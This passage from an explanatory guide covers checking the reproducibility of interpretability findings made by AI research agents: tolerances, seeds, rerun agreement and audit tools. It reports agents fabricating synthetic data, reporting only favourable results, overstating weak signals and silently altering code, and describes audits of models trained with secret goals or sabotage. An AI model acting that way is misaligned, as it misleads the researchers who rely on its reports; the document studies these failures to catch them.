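### Why probabilities vary most in the middle

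The choice between logits and probabilities also affects how closely a replay will match. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran exam questions in batches with other questions and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. They tested four language models on four types of GPU, with 50 runs per configuration. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%.

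The large variations were mostly in probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8. Those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The underlying logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the formula that converts logits into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is its logit minus the other's. A small change in d changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Raising d by 0.1 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but moves 0.99 only to 0.991.

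If the experiment reports probabilities, a tolerance suited to a confident prediction would therefore be too strict for an uncertain one. Logit differences vary more evenly, so they are easier to compare across prompts. Fu and colleagues found similar variation on all four types of GPU and in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and more variation in larger batches. They used only bfloat16 on single GPUs, so their figures are a poor guide to float32 experiments.

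### A cutoff that changes the circuit

Small differences matter most when a program uses a number to make a yes-or-no decision. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that searches for circuits by patching one connection at a time. It starts at the model's output and decides which incoming connections matter. Then it moves back to the components those connections come from and tests their incoming connections.

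Suppose the cutoff is 0.0100 and the original search finds a circuit of ten connections. One of them, from one head to the output, has an effect of 0.0101. In the replay, rounding changes this to 0.0099, so the search discards the connection and never reaches the three connections that feed the head. A difference of 0.0002 has removed four of the ten connections, and a checker who compares the two circuits will think the original finding has mostly failed.

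Comparing the measured effects before comparing the lists avoids this mistake. Every score that both searches computed would agree to within 0.0002, and the searches would first disagree about a connection almost exactly at the cutoff. The agent's report can also mark such connections as borderline, so that nobody bases an explanation on them.

### Seeds and the choice of prompts

Experiments often include random choices, such as which names to put in a sentence or how much noise to add to a corrupted prompt. A program generates these choices from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed and software, it makes the same choices in the same order.

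The seed alone may not reproduce the sentences an agent used. If the agent sets the seed in one notebook cell and runs the next cell twice, the second run draws different sentences, but a clean run from the top will return the first set. A library update may also change which sentences the same seed draws. Saving the sentences themselves avoids both problems and takes almost no space. For text that a model samples at a temperature above 0, SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a separate seed for each request, so the other requests in the batch don't affect the random draw.

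Fixing the prompts makes an experiment repeatable but hides how much the result depends on them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this dependence for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks included the one with the two names and another in which the model has to give a later year than the one in the prompt. They used bootstrap resampling, drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original dataset to create 100 new ones, and ran the whole circuit search on each.

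The Jaccard index compares two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connections in common. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of six connections each would mean sharing a little over four.

Bootstrap resampling is a demanding test because each new dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in a large original. Agreement was higher when Méloux and colleagues drew fresh datasets from the same source (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). Even so, a checker who repeats a circuit search on new prompts shouldn't expect to find the same circuit.

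Much of the variation comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues used exact patching on connections in GPT-2 small and found that the effect of a typical connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. The faster gradient-based estimates varied even more, often by more than their average. When connections were selected using these noisy scores, small changes led to different circuits, as in the ACDC example.

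The search settings also mattered. In one version of Llama, combining the scores differently produced a circuit whose overlap with the most typical one was only 0.086. Replaying a circuit search therefore requires the original settings, but a checker who wants to test whether the circuit is real should vary them on purpose.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A claim about one named head is simpler because nothing has to be selected, but the head's average effect still depends on which sentences are used. In the invented run, the ten sentences the agent left out must have averaged a drop of 0.4, compared with 1.2 for the first ten.

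### Setting the tolerance

The researcher should set the tolerance before anyone replays the experiment, and base it on measurements. The researcher should first repeat the original run on the same machine with nothing changed. A patching experiment without gradients should give identical results. If it doesn't, the code probably makes a random choice that the record doesn't specify, and the researcher should find it before going further.

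Next, the researcher repeats the experiment with changes a checker is likely to make, such as a different batch size or type of GPU, while keeping the sentences and weights the same. The researcher records each result with the conditions that produced it. Fu and colleagues report both the standard deviation and the range, which is useful because the range shows the worst case. They used 50 runs, enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 10%. Ten runs give an estimate to within about 24%, which is enough for most patching results and takes ten minutes if each run takes one minute.

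Suppose the corrected average drop for head 9.9 is 0.8, and ten repeats in float32 differ by at most 0.00002. A tolerance of 0.0001 allows for more variation on hardware the researcher didn't try and is still 8,000 times smaller than the effect. In bfloat16, the repeats might differ by 0.03, so a tolerance of 0.05 would be reasonable.

The researcher then compares the tolerance with the effect in the claim. A replay can test a drop of 0.8 in either format. A drop of 0.04 is smaller than the bfloat16 tolerance, so a replay that found no effect would still count as agreement. Testing that drop requires float32 or more sentences. If the agent claims that one head matters more than another, the relevant effect is the difference between their drops. Two heads with drops of 0.80 and 0.78 can't be ranked reliably in bfloat16, even though both drops are large.

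A replay on new sentences needs a separate tolerance. If the drops on the twenty sentences have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.5 / √20 = 0.11. The difference between the averages of two independent sets of twenty has a standard error of about 0.16, and doubling that gives a tolerance of 0.32.

| What the checker changes | Invented tolerance for a drop of 0.8 |
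|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| GPU or batch size, in float32 | 0.0001 |
| GPU or batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.05 |
| The sentences | 0.32 |

A result of 0.6 would agree with the original if the checker had written new sentences, but would be a clear failure to reproduce it if the checker had used the saved ones.

Percentages make poor tolerances for small effects. Ten percent of 0.8 is 0.08, which is looser than the measured spread, while ten percent of a control result of zero leaves no room for rounding. Small changes in accuracy can also be hard to distinguish from numerical variation. In the three-number addition task, zeroing L15H31 alone lowered accuracy by 2 points, which was only two answers. If the top logits were nearly tied on a few sums, a different batch size could flip one or two answers without any intervention. Saving the logits for each sum would show how close those answers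 were.

A tolerance written down in advance serves the same purpose as a number in one of HyVE's predictions. The gap between the reported 1.2 and the replayed 0.8 exceeds every tolerance given above for replays on the same sentences, so the replay fails, and looking for the cause leads to the ten missing sentences.

When a replay falls just outside the tolerance, the checker can restore the original batch size or run both versions in float32. A rounding difference should then shrink or disappear, while a bug or a missing sentence will leave the gap unchanged. Thinking Machines Lab criticises loosening the tolerance whenever a test fails, since the failure may be the only sign of a real error. A library update can also change the experiment itself, as the new model loader in TransformerLens does for zero ablation, and the tolerance for rounding should be narrow enough to catch that.

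## Running the agent again and comparing its conclusions

A tolerance is useful when the original and the replay run the same code. When the agent runs again, it writes new code and may choose different sentences, patch different positions and word its conclusion differently. The researcher must then compare two investigations that often have no corresponding numbers.

### How identical starts lead to different experiments

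One reason runs differ is that the driving model samples each token at random. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case in which a customer-service agent has four possible next actions. At a temperature of 1, the most likely action has a probability of 0.64, so the agent does something else in more than a third of runs. The probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.45 at a temperature of 2.

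A different draw, which may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, can change an agent's tool call. The new call's result goes into the next request and affects every later choice. If the invented agent had a 90% chance of making the same choice at each of its fourteen tool calls, it would repeat the whole sequence in only about 23% of runs (0.9¹⁴).

One early result can change all the experiments that follow. The original agent distinguished between its two hypotheses about head 9.9 with a sentence in which Tom was both the first name and the repeated one. A rerun might instead use "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Tom is now the first name and the unrepeated one, so both hypotheses predict the same result. An agent that overlooked this could take the result as support for the first-name hypothesis and design its remaining experiments around that hypothesis.

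*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate office software, reports that the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another on the same expense claim. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications, where an early difference can affect more later decisions.

Two runs of an agent can differ for reasons other than the random draw, such as batch effects on a shared server, a new version of the harness that assembles the request differently, or an update to the model served under the same name. If nothing else changes, fixing the seed is enough to repeat the text. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with two copies of GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. The copies should write identical text if they start from the same seed.

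A researcher who runs the agent on an open model locally could therefore repeat an entire run exactly, if every tool also returned the same results. But an exact repeat would add no evidence about what the agent tends to conclude.

### When the driving model is no longer available

If a company retires a hosted model, outsiders can no longer rerun an agent that depends on it. They can still replay a stored transcript, because the recorded tool calls need only the target model.

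The transcript records only the choices the agent made in that run, so it can't show how often other runs would reach the same conclusion. If that matters, the researcher has to rerun the agent during the project and archive all the transcripts, because rerunning it may be impossible a year later.

### How often conclusions change

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) provides unusually clean measurements of agreement between repeated runs, though from finance. Agents analysed simulated data and decided whether it showed that investment returns were predictable. Each agent analysed each sample three times, so the data couldn't explain any disagreement among the three runs.

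| Driving model | All three conclusions matched, no pattern in the data | All three matched, weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80% | 85% |
| Sol | 85% | 70% |
| Terra | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% |

Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, so Qwen3-32B's conclusions about the weak pattern were no more repeatable than coin tosses. The differences between the other three models are less certain, because each percentage comes from only 20 samples. A result of 85% is compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 95%.

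Repeated runs have more ways to disagree when a question has more than two possible answers. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that 29.3% of final answers differed between two runs of a GPT-4.1 research agent on 300 short-answer questions. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on rediscovering published findings about language models and scores their written conclusions from 0 to 100. On one task, Claude Code's three runs averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1. Two perfect scores and one zero would give those figures.

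Runs that use different experiments can still reach similar results. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents changed different training settings of a language model in each of three runs, yet finished with nearly equal error scores of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. The agents had the same score to guide them in all three runs, but an agent explaining an attention head usually has no such score to follow.

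*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found a similar contrast in its repeated runs. Improvements from routine engineering, such as using a stronger base model, appeared in every run, while those that depended on a new insight varied more. An explanation of a head is closer to an insight, so it is likely to vary between reruns too.

### Fifteen groupings of each circuit

The most direct evidence on interpretability agents comes from a March 2026 study by Haklay and colleagues. They gave an agent six circuits that other researchers had already explained. Two handle the task with the two names, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four compare years, complete acronyms, recall an object's colour and track which object is in which box. The circuits range from 8 to 64 components.

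The agent, driven by Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and twenty prompts, so it didn't have to find the circuit itself. It investigated each component separately and wrote a description of its role. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions into clusters, without running further experiments.

Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times for each task and repeated the clustering five times per analysis, giving fifteen clusterings per task. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component over about 4.5 rounds of experiments. A judge model, GPT-5, compared the descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well but usually fell short of a perfect match. Overall, it did no better than a simpler one-shot system, in which Claude interprets a fixed set of results without choosing any experiments.

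They also wanted a measure that didn't rely on published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so the size of the change can serve as a distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its cluster, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is

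s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all heads. A score near 1 means that the clusters are tight and well separated. A score near 0 means that they overlap, and a negative score means that many heads are closer to another cluster than to their own. Haklay and colleagues report scores for five of the tasks.

| Task | Random clusters | Published clusters | Agent's mean | Agent's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
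| Two names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Two names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 |

The acronym task has the largest gap between the best score and the mean. The agent's average clustering scored about zero but its best scored 0.30, so someone who saw only the best would conclude that the agent had beaten the human researchers, who scored 0.16. Chance variation among the clusterings is enough to explain a gap of this size, because the highest of fifteen independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which here would be 0.27.

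The clusterings scored most consistently on the box task, where they were also worst. Averaging over 64 heads may explain part of that consistency. Even so, the task shows that an agent can produce similarly poor results on every run.

Haklay and colleagues note that both kinds of evaluation varied substantially from run to run, which they attribute to randomness in the driving model. The agent's choice of experiments can't be the only source, because the one-shot system chose no experiments and its scores on the GPT-2 names task varied even more (−0.08 ± 0.13). Some of the variation must come from how Claude interprets the results or forms the clusters.

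They suggest using the silhouette score to choose the most coherent of several runs. This is reasonable where coherence correlates with accuracy, as on the GPT-2 names task, where the two had a rank correlation of 0.74. On Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03, so choosing the most coherent clustering wouldn't have helped find the one closest to the published answer.

### Agreement that comes from memory

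Agreement between reruns is weak evidence if the model driving the agent learned the published answer in training. When Haklay and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1's recall of the GPT-2 names circuit, its list included all three name mover heads and all four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Switching to another company's model therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check, since both companies may have trained on the same paper.

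The transcripts gave little sign of this knowledge. Claude didn't mention recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. Its answers were also imperfect, although it could list the correct ones when asked. A checker therefore can't rule out memorisation by searching a transcript for phrases like "name mover".

Guessing can have the same effect. Claude said each time that it didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, yet it often outlined a mechanism broadly like the published one. There are a limited number of plausible ways to look up an object in a list, so ten runs might all guess the same one.

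To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results on the names task. They shuffled the values in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The agent saw true results mixed with shuffled ones, with the mixing level α ranging from 0 (only true results) to 1 (only shuffled ones). The experiment used seven levels, with three seeds each. The agent's accuracy barely fell up to α = 0.7, then dropped substantially above that. An agent that only recited the published answer would have done equally well at every level, so memory alone can't explain the real agent's performance.

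The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Suppose head 9.9 gives 0.8 of its attention to the right name, and shuffling moves that 0.8 to another word and leaves the right name with almost nothing. At α = 0.6, the right name gets about 0.32 and the other word 0.48. If the shuffle picks a different word in each sentence, the right name is still the only word with a sizeable share in every sentence. The agent could find this pattern without remembering the paper, but it could also use its memory of the paper to fill in what the noise had hidden.

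The drop above 0.7 doesn't show that the agent could have solved the task without prior knowledge. An agent that used the published answer to interpret its results would also do worse when those results became nonsense.

Before counting agreement as evidence, a researcher can ask the model driving the agent, in a separate session, what it knows about the circuit. If it answers correctly, the reruns provide little support for the finding. Even a wrong answer is only mildly reassuring, given how well Claude guessed the box-tracking mechanism. A target model with an unpublished mechanism makes a better test because the agent can't recall the answer from a publication.

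### When the minority is right

An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. In 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal. Human teams had already attempted the same audit, but people can't repeat it fairly once they know the answer. Researchers can restart an agent from the same state as often as they like.

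Single investigations found the goal 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this exercise while developing the agent, so both figures may be higher than they would be on a new exercise.

If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43%. With ten runs it would be 75%. So if Anthropic pooled many more than four runs, the combined system succeeded less often than this calculation predicts. The runs may have repeated the same mistakes, or the outer loop may have failed to identify a correct finding.

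A majority vote would have done badly here because most runs missed the goal. When an agent has to search for something rare, one run that finds it and produces evidence for it counts for more than seven that don't find it. The agreement rate measures how reliably the agent reaches a conclusion, so checking whether the conclusion is true requires examining the experiments behind it.

Later work has used many more repetitions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat tools alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts for the target model. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, so the rates would be lower if it had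 to commit to one conclusion.

The results for individual behaviours show why one run per tool isn't enough. The agent identified one behaviour, excessive deference to users, in 17 of 64 runs with the chat tools and in 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries from another auditing agent. At those rates, a researcher who ran each version once would have a 47% chance of seeing the better one succeed and the worse one fail. Otherwise, the two would tie or the worse one would come out ahead.

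In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) paired an auditing agent with a human. Together, the agent and the human identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. This was an easier test than the secret goal because the three saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide their behaviour.

### How many reruns are enough

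Suppose three reruns all reach the original conclusion. Let p be the agreement rate, the probability that another run with the same setup would agree. If p were only 0.37, three reruns would still all agree with probability 0.37³ = 5%. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence only that p is at least about 37%. When all n reruns agree, the lower bound is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Reruns, all agreeing | One-sided 95% lower bound on the agreement rate |
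|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

If nine of ten agree, the bound falls from 74% to 61%. The ten don't include the original run, because its conclusion is the one the others have to match.

The formula assumes that the reruns are independent and equally likely to agree. Each should start in a new session with a fresh copy of the files and no access to earlier reports or saved notes. Response caching has to be off, and on a deterministic server each run needs its own seed. Otherwise the reruns may be identical. A model update partway through also breaks the assumption, because the later runs come from a different agent.

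The fifteen clusterings by Haklay and colleagues form three sets, and the five in each set used the same experiments, so they aren't fifteen independent investigations. If all fifteen had agreed on a head's role, treating them as independent would give a lower bound of 82%, while counting only the three separate analyses would give 37%.

The independence assumption still holds when an agent has memorised the paper. Such an agent may have an agreement rate of 95%, and 59 agreeing reruns would show this, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether its experiments support the answer.

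Three reruns are enough to reveal a very unstable conclusion, and ten are a sensible minimum for calling one stable. Reaching 90% takes 29 reruns. At about fourteen tool calls per run, that may be affordable for one head, but not for a circuit of 64 components. A researcher can save money by rerunning the agent only on the components the main claim depends on.

### Comparing conclusions written in prose

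Haklay and colleagues publish two descriptions of head 9.9, one from the agent and one from the one-shot system. The two conflict when compared claim by claim, although both sound like descriptions of a name mover head.

| Claim about head 9.9 | Agent | One-shot system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the person who isn't acting | Yes | Yes | Agree |
| Makes that person's name more likely | Yes | Yes | Agree |
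| Carries the name itself | No, because patching didn't transfer specific names | Yes, it copies the name | Conflict |
| Works only for human names | Yes | Not mentioned | Can't compare |

A patching experiment could settle the third row, but another vote wouldn't. In the invented run, the patch from the Tom and Anna sentence raised the logit of "Anna", which would support the claim that the head carries the name.

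Before starting the reruns, the researcher should list the claims and decide which one is central. For head 9.9, the central claim might be that the head copies the unrepeated name. A rerun that contradicts this claim counts as a disagreement with the original, but one that adds a detail about human names does not. The person comparing the reports shouldn't know which came from the original run. *FIRE-Bench* also scores conclusions claim by claim, using F₁, which combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with the share of the reference claims that the agent found.

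A language model can do the comparison if there are many reports. When GPT-4.1 judged the same answers twice in *DR Tulu*, the average scores changed by at most 1.3 points, much less than the differences between runs. But a consistent judge can still be too lenient. Haklay and colleagues' judge had to match each description to one of the published ones, so even a vague description got a match. The year-comparison task had only two options, so a random choice would be right half the time. A judge comparing reruns should be able to answer "neither".

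Two reports can also differ because the component behaves differently on different text. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Two agents that tested this head on different sentences could disagree and both be accurate. Running each agent's code on the other's sentences would show whether the choice of sentences explains the disagreement.

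### Which runs to report

A report should always give the number of reruns and how many agreed. If they all agree on the central claim, the report need only describe one run in full, with the other transcripts in the archive. If they disagree, or if the researcher picked the best run, readers need the conclusions of every run.

For runs that either succeed or fail, *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs, and the share solved in all three. These figures can differ widely. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every run would solve 94% of tasks at least once but only 22% all three times. The share solved at least once suits a search for new ideas that someone will check afterwards. If people will rely on the work after a single run, the share solved in all three is more suitable.

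A stable average can also hide changes in individual results. In *Unsatz* (2026), a set of 80 discovery problems, each agent solved about the same share in every repetition, but the outcome on individual problems often changed. Some of that change may come from the data, since each repetition used different random noise. A reader deciding whether to believe a finding about one head needs the results for that head, not the agent's overall success rate.

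The researcher should fix the number of reruns in advance. If each rerun has only a 50% chance of agreeing with the original report, someone who keeps going until three agree will need six reruns on average. Reporting only those three would hide the disagreements and make the conclusion look more reliable than it is.

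## Checking a reported finding against its executable record

A checker who has an agent's report and the folder behind it can test the finding without rerunning the agent. The checker first compares the report with the recorded outputs, then compares the plan with the code, re-executes the code, reimplements the experiment without seeing the report, and finally tests the finding on a new model or new data. This order makes sense because an early failure usually points to a particular line and can make later steps unnecessary, such as reimplementing an ablation that the agent never ran.

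### Errors that agents make

Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent of the test suite a software agent can run to check its code. A research agent has to judge for itself whether an experiment is finished and whether a result is too good to be true, and Goodfire found that its own agents tended to be optimistic in these judgments.

When a bug blocked the real experiment, an agent might generate synthetic data and continue. In Goodfire's example, an agent can't download a dataset, so it draws the trend it expected to find. Other agents made weak results look better by reporting only the inputs that worked or by calling an F₁ score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", though random guessing also scores about 0.5 when half the test cases are positive. Agents also mistook bugs for breakthroughs and accepted accuracies of 100% without questioning them.

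Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found similar problems in two systems that carry out machine-learning projects from idea to paper. They gave the systems an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither could rely on memory. Both systems sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the one supplied, without saying so in their papers. Both also favoured experiments with high test scores when choosing what to report, which tends to make the reported scores too high.

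| Error | Step that exposes it | What the checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data passed off as a result | Matching the plan to the code | The code generates numbers where the plan calls for a dataset |
| Selective reporting | Matching the report to the recorded outputs | The transcript contains results that the report leaves out |
| A bug taken for a discovery | Reimplementation | A separately written program gives a different result |

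Re-execution is missing from the table because it would usually repeat all three errors.

### Matching the report to the recorded outputs

The checker lists the claims in the report and finds the notebook output or tool result behind each number. If a number matches, as the 1.2 for head 9.9 does, the checker must still check whether the output supports the claim in which the number appears.

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, an agent that carries out a version of all five checking steps. Several of its cases show why the wording matters. In the case of the "strongly supports" verdict, the evaluated agent's own notebook contained the −4.2% result that contradicted the verdict. That agent had carried out all five steps of its plan, so comparing the plan with the code would not have revealed the error, which was only in the conclusion.

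Another research agent looked for the circuit that a model uses to recognise questions it can't answer from the given text. The agent presented its circuit as important, but its own validation showed that removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. MechEvalAgent reported this figure, while the human expert who checked the same work wrote only that the justification was insufficient.

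A reported number can also appear in the record but measure something other than what the report claims. In a study of how models process instructions in different languages, the research agent reported a neuron's support value of +0.13 as its value for the whole task. A human expert noticed that it came from the translation part alone, an error MechEvalAgent had missed. Searching the notebook for "0.13" would have found a match, so the checker also needs to see which data went into the calculation.

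To catch selective reporting, the checker starts from the record, goes through the tool calls that ran an experiment, and marks those whose results appear in the report. Leaving out a failed trial run is normal, but if an agent tested a hundred inputs and described one, the report should give both numbers.

### Matching the plan to the code

For each step in the plan, the checker finds the code that carries it out, then looks in that code for anything the plan doesn't mention. A slice such as `[:10]` shortens a dataset. A random number generator may replace real data, and a branch that runs after an error may switch to a different model or method. The checker should also look for results that someone typed into the code as numbers.

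This step can reveal the missing sentences in the invented run before anyone uses a GPU. The agent that studied acronyms left a similar slice, `examples[:20]`, in its code, and a reader who knew to look for one could have found it in seconds.

Reading the code can also clear an agent of suspicion. In one of the MechEvalAgent cases, a human expert criticised a research agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. The code switched models only if the intended one failed to load. The reason was in the record, though the agent should also have given it in the report.

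Sometimes a reported finding has no code to check it against. One of the human-written projects in the study proposes a method for erasing a concept from a language model, and its paper reports two tests of whether the concept is gone. In one, the researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to look for traces of the concept in the model's activations. In the other, they attack the model with prompts designed to bring the concept back. MechEvalAgent found no code for training the probes or running the attacks. Nobody can rerun those tests, so a checker should mark them as unverified rather than wrong.

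Another language model can do a first pass over the code. Goodfire has used critic agents that review finished experiments, and others that monitor a session and intervene when they detect a shortcut. In one case, GPT-5 read a Claude Code transcript and found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Using a model from another company may help, since two copies of one model are more likely to overlook the same mistake.

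### Re-executing the code

The checker runs the notebook from the top in a fresh environment and compares the outputs with the recorded ones, using a tolerance chosen beforehand. In the MechEvalAgent study, missing packages, model-loading errors and tensors of the wrong shape caused many of the failures in both human and agent work. One published project on how models track the beliefs of characters in a story included a notebook that wouldn't open because the file lacked its closing brackets. The human expert identified this cause, while MechEvalAgent reported only that the notebook wasn't runnable.

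A crash doesn't always count against the finding. Research agents often hit an error early in a notebook, inspect the tensor that caused it and fix the problem in a later cell. The checker should test whether the cells that produced the reported numbers run and give the same numbers again, and note any crashes in other cells.

If an agent re-runs the code, someone has to check what it ran. Bai and colleagues told their evaluator to copy the original code and run it unchanged, but it sometimes ran only selected functions or altered the copy without reporting it. Comparing checksums of the original and the copy would reveal any alteration, and the execution log would show which parts ran.

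### Reimplementing without the report

MechEvalAgent's replicator runs on the same model as the evaluator, in a new session without the report. It works from the plan, the walkthrough and the existing implementation. Because it can see the existing code, it may copy a bug, which makes this a weaker test than writing the experiment from a description alone. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results and checks whether the replicator drew on outside sources or remembered material.

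Results have to match within 5%. In the acronym case, the replicator got 0.72, about 9% higher than the reported 0.66, so the check failed. The two agents' circuits overlapped, which suggests that the fault lay more in how the circuit was evaluated than in the circuit itself. With a 10% tolerance, the result would have passed despite the undisclosed choice of twenty examples.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested reimplementation on a larger scale, using 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted the methods from each paper and made copies of the tables with the numbers removed. An agent then received these and the original data, and wrote Python code to fill in the tables. It never saw the paper, the results or the original code. In early trials,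 agents that could see the results often copied them.

Kohler and colleagues compared seven combinations of driving model and harness. The share of reproduced regression coefficients with the same sign as the originals ranged from 75% to 91% across the combinations. Always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%, only a little below the weakest combination. For the best combination, over 80% of the coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original. These figures exclude the coefficients that the agents failed to produce, about a fifth of the total on average.

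The limit of 1.96 standard errors is generous here because it allows for the variation expected with a new sample. The agents had the original data, so a correct reimplementation should match almost exactly. By that stricter measure, the strongest agents got a little over 40% of the coefficients right.

Mismatches can also come from the agent doing the reimplementation. Kohler and colleagues had two of their agents reimplement twenty papers three times each. When they compared the same coefficient across two runs by the same agent, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. A checker who gets a mismatch should therefore reimplement the experiment once or twice more before attributing the mismatch to the original.

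The most common source of mismatches was the papers' descriptions, which often left out a choice or contradicted the code. One paper omitted the codes its data used for party membership. One agent wrongly guessed that 100 meant Democrat, and another correctly guessed 200. The second agent's match was partly luck, so a matching result doesn't prove that a description is complete.

A language model assigned these causes. Human auditors confirmed that 49 of 53 sampled differences were meaningful, but they agreed with the stated cause in only 33 of the 49 and were unsure about ten more. The ranking of causes is therefore tentative, although the examples make it plausible that descriptions leave out a lot.

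Interpretability reports can also omit details like the party code, such as whether an ablation used zero or the mean, or whether position 13 counts the start marker. When a reimplementation disagrees with the report, the checker should finish it, save the result, and only then open the original code to look for an omitted choice. If there is one, correcting the description may be enough. People had already reproduced every paper in the social-science sample using its original code. An agent's report usually hasn't been checked this way, so a mismatch is more likely than in that sample to mean that the finding is wrong.

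Withholding the results requires enforcement. The original papers and code were on the same machine as the agents, outside their assigned folder, so Kohler and colleagues searched the logs for every file path and web address an agent had used, inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any in which the agent had seen forbidden material. They also used a language model to look for results that a script printed without calculating them from the data. The model cleared 299 of 336 runs. The other 37, which included some with too little evidence to judge, had lower average grades than the cleared runs, so hard-coded results probably don't explain the agents' success.

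Percentage tolerances work poorly for results close to zero, so their grading rules use the absolute difference when the original value is within 0.001 of zero. A difference under 0.002 gets the top grade. The same rule would suit control experiments in interpretability.

### Trying a new model or new data

A finding can pass the first four steps and still hold only for the sentences the agent used. The claim that head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name should also hold for new names and for sentences that aren't about giving. Head 9.9 of a different model is an unrelated component, so to test the claim there, the checker would have to predict that some head in that model does the same job, find the best candidate, and patch it.

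MechEvalAgent's version of this test is easy to pass because the evaluator gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset and needs only one successful example. If a false finding had a 50% chance of appearing to hold on each attempt, it would pass 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). All the research agents' outputs passed, and the only failures were human-written projects, whose code was often tailored to one type of model. Human experts objected that the evaluator sometimes checked only whether early layers play a similar role in another model, which is weak evidence about a specific circuit.

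In a stricter test, the checker would choose the new model, the dataset and the smallest effect that counts before running anything. If the finding then fails on the new model, the checker should narrow the claim to GPT-2 small, where the original result still stands.

### The MechEvalAgent study

In a study published in February 2026, Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent on thirty research outputs in three groups of ten. In the first group, a research agent was given the hypothesis and repeated known work, such as the circuit for the names task or a small model that does modular addition. The second group addressed open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm or why it struggles to produce a set number of words. The third group consisted of published projects by human researchers.

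The evaluator, which runs on Claude Code and uses Scribe's notebooks, answers a checklist of 23 yes-or-no items. Nine concern coherence, meaning whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together and follow the instructions. Eleven concern reproducibility and three concern generalisation. Some items don't apply to every output. The evaluator checked each output three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time.

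| Problem | Share of outputs or checks that failed |
|---|---|
| At least one reproducibility item | Over 90% of outputs |
| At least one coherence item | 80% of outputs |
| No adequate measure of uncertainty, such as error bars | 80% of outputs |
| Faults in the code, averaged over four items | 60% of checks |
| Plan not fully carried out | 23.3% of outputs |
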